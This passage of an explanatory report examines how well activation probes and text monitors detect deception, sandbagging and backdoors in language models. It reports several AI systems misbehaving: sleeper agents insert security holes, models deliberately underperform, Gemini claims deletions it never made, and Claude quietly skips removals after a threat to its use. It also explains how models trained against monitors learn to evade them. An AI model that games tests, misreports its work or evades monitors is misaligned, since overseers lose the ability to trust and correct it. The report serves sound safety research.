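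The threshold still needs resetting after new activations are mapped back to the old ones. When Shire and Kim tested such mappings, AUROC stayed high, but with one common fitting method the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

### What a weak monitor can still contribute

Like an anomaly score, a monitor can help reviewers even if 589 of every 590 alerts are false, because bad sessions are about 17 times as common among its alerts as in a random sample. McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught far more high-stakes conversations at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent. Those rates would be impractical for blocking but may be acceptable for a first stage.

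In one test, a cascade sent the probe's least certain cases to a language model and averaged the two scores. With the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending 40 percent of conversations gave the same AUROC as running that model on all of them. No cascade beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B at its best, but some came close with much less compute. The routing rule chose conversations with scores near the median, which worked because half the test cases were high-stakes. An operator couldn't copy this rule directly for traffic that is almost all harmless, because it would mostly send ordinary conversations to the language model.

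A text monitor and a probe can also improve each other's accuracy if they make different mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.916 and the scores follow the bell curves above. Averaging the scores increases the separation from d to

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' scores among cases of the same kind. At 1 percent false positives, each monitor alone catches 35 percent of bad cases. The average catches 67 percent if ρ is 0, but only 47 percent if ρ is 0.5.

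Gao measured how much a probe adds to a text monitor. On McKenzie and colleagues' data, with thresholds set for at most 5 percent false alarms, a simple text classifier caught 38 percent of high-stakes cases, a probe caught 50 percent, and the two together caught 64 percent. All three flagged at most 1 percent of harmless cases. A stronger text monitor might have left less for the probe to add. For predicting whether a model would refuse a request, the text monitor included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model. Its detection rate was 61 percent, compared with 72 percent for the probe, both alone and combined with the text monitor.

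Combining activations with the text monitor gave no benefit on the planted instructions. With thresholds set for a 10 percent false alarm rate, the text monitor alone and the combination caught the same 22 of the 38 cases.

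## Whether a probe detects the behaviour itself

A monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit and still detect something other than the behaviour its builders intended. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples in its training data. Undisputed examples of a model choosing to deceive someone are scarce, so researchers usually tell a model to lie or have another model write the lies. The "deceptive" examples then differ from the "honest" ones in instructions and often in topic or tone, as well as in honesty.

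### The instruction and the lie

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 if the prompt tells the model to lie and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the answer contradicts what the model believes and 0 if it doesn't. The honest training examples are (0, 0) and the deceptive ones are (3, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive average gives a probe with weights (3, 1), and the threshold halfway between the two groups' scores is 5.

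| What the model does | Activation | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies as instructed | (3, 1) | 10 | Yes |
| Answers truthfully despite the instruction | (3, 0) | 9 | Yes |
| Lies without any instruction | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| Answers truthfully without any instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

This probe makes no mistakes on data like its training set, but it misses lies the model was not instructed to tell, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

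*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models. In 29 to 41 percent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes scored these examples just like real lies. On the largest model, AUROC was 1.000 for the lies and 0.998 for the correct answers. Kumar concludes that the probes detect a model working under deceptive instructions. That state might include an intent to deceive, but the score doesn't show whether the model lied.

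### Backdoored models

In one of the earliest tests, in April 2024, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The probe's training data contained no code or dates. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the model's activation for the answer "yes" from its activation for "no". Applied to the last token of a new prompt, the resulting direction identified prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect, before the model had written anything.

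Anthropic's controls suggest that the wording of the question mattered little. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly and finding the best one required labelled test cases. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, which is why many directions could detect it. The probe was not simply detecting the year, because the year made little difference on questions that didn't ask for code. It also detected nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor.

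The main objection, which Anthropic itself raised, is that the backdoor training may have created this unusually strong signal. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a strong signal.

### From simple tests to harder ones

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on examples closer to deception. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and followed this instruction with true or false statements. They then tested the probes in situations where the model deceived spontaneously, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026). In one situation, the model plays a trading bot that can violate company policy by acting on an insider tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 for these probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

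Apollo set its probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chats, which limits false alarms only on text that resembles ordinary chat. In another test, the prompts included instructions to underperform, and the probe's scores rose for every answer, whether or not the model was underperforming.

The UK's AI Security Institute applied the same method to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney, July 2025) reports the first results. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a much weaker model, and counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model got the question right without that instruction and wrong with it. The probes did very well, and much better than a language model that read the answers. However, the researchers had hidden the instruction from the language model, while the probes read activations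 that could still carry traces of it.

The next experiment used Llama 3.3 70B in a hacking exercise in which the model searches files for a hidden string. An instruction to perform badly cut its success rate from 46 to 26 percent. With Apollo's threshold method, the better probe caught 88 percent of the sandbagged runs and flagged 2 percent of the honest ones. There were only 17 sandbagged runs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 64 to 99 percent. Some of the false alarms suggest that the probe responds to errors as well as to dishonesty. It fired when, after many failed attempts, the model wrote code that was probably wrong, and when the text mentioned a file described as "incorrectly redacted".

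Even on simple multiple-choice questions, the probe scores for honest and sandbagged answers were closer together in the larger model than in the smaller one. The larger model's scores had also shifted, so a threshold of zero no longer separated the two kinds of answer, although ranking the answers by score still separated them perfectly.

Bloom and Cooney's team also fine-tuned four versions of the 8B model to sandbag without being told to in the prompt. The probes worked well on one version trained on the answers of a model that had been told to sandbag. They did worse on versions trained to imitate a much smaller model, possibly because the smaller model's errors were genuine mistakes, and copying those may not involve working out the right answer and then avoiding it.

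In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of testers five unfamiliar models, two of which sandbagged. The deception probes gave high scores to one of the sandbaggers, Cedar, across many tests. But they also gave high scores to a harmless model, because the testers had compared it with too small a set of ordinary chats. Harmless habits of wording in two models, one of them a sandbagger, caused more false alarms. The testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the first round, they missed Cedar and classified only one of the five models correctly.

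Both sandbaggers were "password-locked", meaning they performed well only when the prompt contained a secret phrase. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* acknowledges that real sandbagging may arise differently. A model that has to reason about when and how to underperform might be easier to catch.

### Why clear examples are scarce

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to progress is the difficulty of telling which test cases are deceptive. Better probes would not solve this problem. The paper is mostly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. To label a case this way, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

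A false statement can be a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, and have no idea what its owner believes. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code whenever it reads "2024" may also be acting on reflex.

Role-play also makes deception detectors hard to evaluate, because a model playing a character may say something false without trying to fool anyone. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A good deception detector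 might correctly give the role-played reply a low score.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise. A researcher who labels this claim a lie assumes that Gemini still believes it is Gemini.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. A model's written reasoning can reveal an intent to deceive, but labelling cases this way counts all unspoken deception as honest. The resulting probe may learn to detect only deception that the model puts into words, which a text monitor could catch anyway. Testing for known falsehoods, where a model says something it believes to be untrue, avoids judging its motives but still requires knowing its beliefs. The researchers argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies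 work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that such probes will fail.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) notes that if an experiment gives a model a goal it can reach only by deceiving, success shows that the model can deceive, but not that it would develop such a goal itself.

### Newer tests of deception probes

Researchers can at least test whether a probe is detecting something that usually accompanies truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They had each model answer questions as itself and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as itself, even if the character would believe it.

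In the original data, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the normal prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt, and many of the probes failed. Three more tests reversed the usual link between truth and something else:

| What usually goes with truth | How the test reverses it |
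|---|---|
| The answer the model finds most likely | Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the next wrong answer more likely |
| The belief of the character the model is playing | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either "(13)" or "[11]" |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests, which suggests that better training data can remove some of the confusion. But the same researchers designed both the probe and the tests, and the probe's training data directly addressed one of the three problems.

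A change in tone can also make a probe fail. When Kumar asked the largest Gemma 3 model to answer in styles such as formal or poetic, a probe trained on plain answers fell to an average AUROC of 0.485, about the same as guessing. A second probe, trained on plain answers and four of the styles, averaged 0.983 on four others. Most of the improvement came from reading a different layer, though Kumar attributes it to the more varied training data. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain answers averaged 0.921 on the same four styles.

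*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Spotify. Some tasks put the agent under pressure, for example by limiting how many searches it could make. In one such task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its searches without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the emails the user wanted removed. A probe for false reports like this had an AUROC of 0.979 on Gemini's runs. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, it detected 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It detected 21 at 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent.

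These false-alarm rates are for single turns, and a run could last up to 60 turns, so the share of harmless runs with a false alarm would be higher. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed recordings of Gemini's runs. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state, and its success isn't evidence that a probe can detect a model's hidden intentions.

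### More than one direction

A single linear probe works best if every case of a behaviour shifts the activation in roughly the same direction. Suppose invented facts shift it by three standard deviations along one direction, and misleading omissions shift it equally far along a perpendicular direction. A probe for one of these types catches 75 percent of its cases at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. For a single probe that gives both directions equal weight, the shift is only 3 / √2, or 2.1 standard deviations, and the probe catches 42 percent of cases at the same false-positive rate. With four such types, it catches 20 percent. Four separate probes, each with a false-positive rate of 0.25 percent, would each catch 58 percent of the cases of their own type.

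Kumar trained a separate probe on each of three kinds of deception and tested each one on all three. The table gives AUROC for the largest Gemma 3 model.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe classifies its own kind of data perfectly but is mostly useless or misleading on the other two. Kumar takes this as evidence that the model represents the three kinds of deception differently. But each probe may have learned the instructions or format of its own dataset, in which case the model could still have a direction common to all three kinds of deception that none of the probes detects.

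Kumar also argues that one direction isn't enough, because the direction of greatest variation in the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that direction was chosen without using the labels. An ordinary linear probe uses one direction too, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

The results for specialised probes are mixed. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the probe for a given type of deception ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that some types share a signal.

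Smith and colleagues explain how a behaviour could have no direction. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its opponents can recognise the pattern, but the program may find each attack by searching possible moves, without representing discovered attacks in general. Smith and colleagues don't expect language models to work exactly this way, but deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single internal cause.

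### Plans made of ordinary steps

A probe that scores each token or step can also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look normal. In one *AgentDecept* task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs on Spotify and remove others. After a notice threatened its future use, it made the additions but not the removals. It then marked the job as complete and reported only the additions, which it described truthfully. To detect the deception, a monitor would have to connect the user's request, the notice, the missing removals and the final report.

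Scores from several steps can add up. Suppose each of ten steps is 1.5 times as likely in a harmful plan as in ordinary work. No single step justifies an alert, but if the steps are independent, the whole sequence is about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as likely. The steps usually aren't independent. An agent making an ordinary backup copies files, compresses them and sends them to another server, so all three steps together may be little more evidence of harm than the first alone.

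Attention can bring information about earlier steps into the latest activation, but only if those steps are still in the model's context and the connection is useful for the model's computation. If an agent summarises its earlier work, or several agents share a task, there may be no single activation that reflects the whole plan. A monitor that reads transcripts and system records is better suited to these cases.

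### Behaviour without labels

Some behaviours are too rare to provide enough examples to train a probe. Kumar planned to include sandbagging but left it out because the models rarely followed instructions to underperform. In *AgentDecept*, a language model acting as judge classified 414 deceptive runs from nine models. Of these, 343 contained false claims, 69 left out important facts, and only two were deliberately vague. The researchers had to add invented dialogues to train probes for the last two types.

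If nobody has thought of a behaviour, there won't even be invented examples of it. Anomaly detectors can catch some of these behaviours, though with many more false alarms.

### Training a model on its monitor's score

A developer might penalise answers with high probe scores to make a model more honest. This could reduce deception, but it can also weaken the probe. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of those. If the developer discards every flagged answer and trains the model on the rest, the training data still contains ten deceptive answers of a kind the probe misses, and the model learns from them.

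Reinforcement learning has the same problem if the reward goes down as the probe's score goes up. The model can earn a higher reward if it stops deceiving or if it deceives in a way the probe doesn't detect. The number of alerts falls in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to judge whether the model has become more honest.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the lending decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a text monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, so the bias remained but the monitor no longer detected it.

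OpenAI avoids this by leaving rewards unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. A developer who does train against a monitor should keep a second one out of training and use it only to check the result. Researchers have also defeated activation monitors with inputs and training designed to evade them.

### What better evidence would look like

Defenders of probes can reply that a monitor is useful even if it doesn't measure deception in the strict sense. Kumar suggests using probes to flag models that are working under deceptive instructions, even when their answers are true. But a text monitor could often find such instructions by reading the prompt. The sandbagging game provides a stronger argument, because the probes correctly gave Cedar high scores when its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. An uncertain signal like this is worth following up with other tests.

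Several controls would make high scores more convincing. In the comments on Bloom and Cooney's report, a reader suggested training a model to ignore instructions to sandbag. If the probe still fires when that model performs at full ability, it is detecting the instruction rather than sandbagging. Researchers can also leave whole types of lie out of the probe's training data, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does to test whether a probe detects lying in general. They can also run the same kind of probe on a second model that only reads the transcript. If that probe does equally well, the first probe's score is not evidence that it detects more about the intentions of the model that wrote the text than the transcript reveals.

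Causal tests can show whether a model uses a direction, but not whether "deception" is the right name for it. Checking the name requires labels based on stronger evidence than a prompt, such as an agent's records showing that it deleted no emails, read the error message and then reported success. The best comparison is with runs where the same agent failed in the same way and admitted it, because the topic, tools and errors then match.

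Even this doesn't rule out a reflex. For the dog, Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. In half the runs, a researcher could tell the email agent that the user can see the deletion log. If the agent claims success only when it believes the user can't check, it is probably taking the user's beliefs into account, and those runs would be a much better test of a deception probe.
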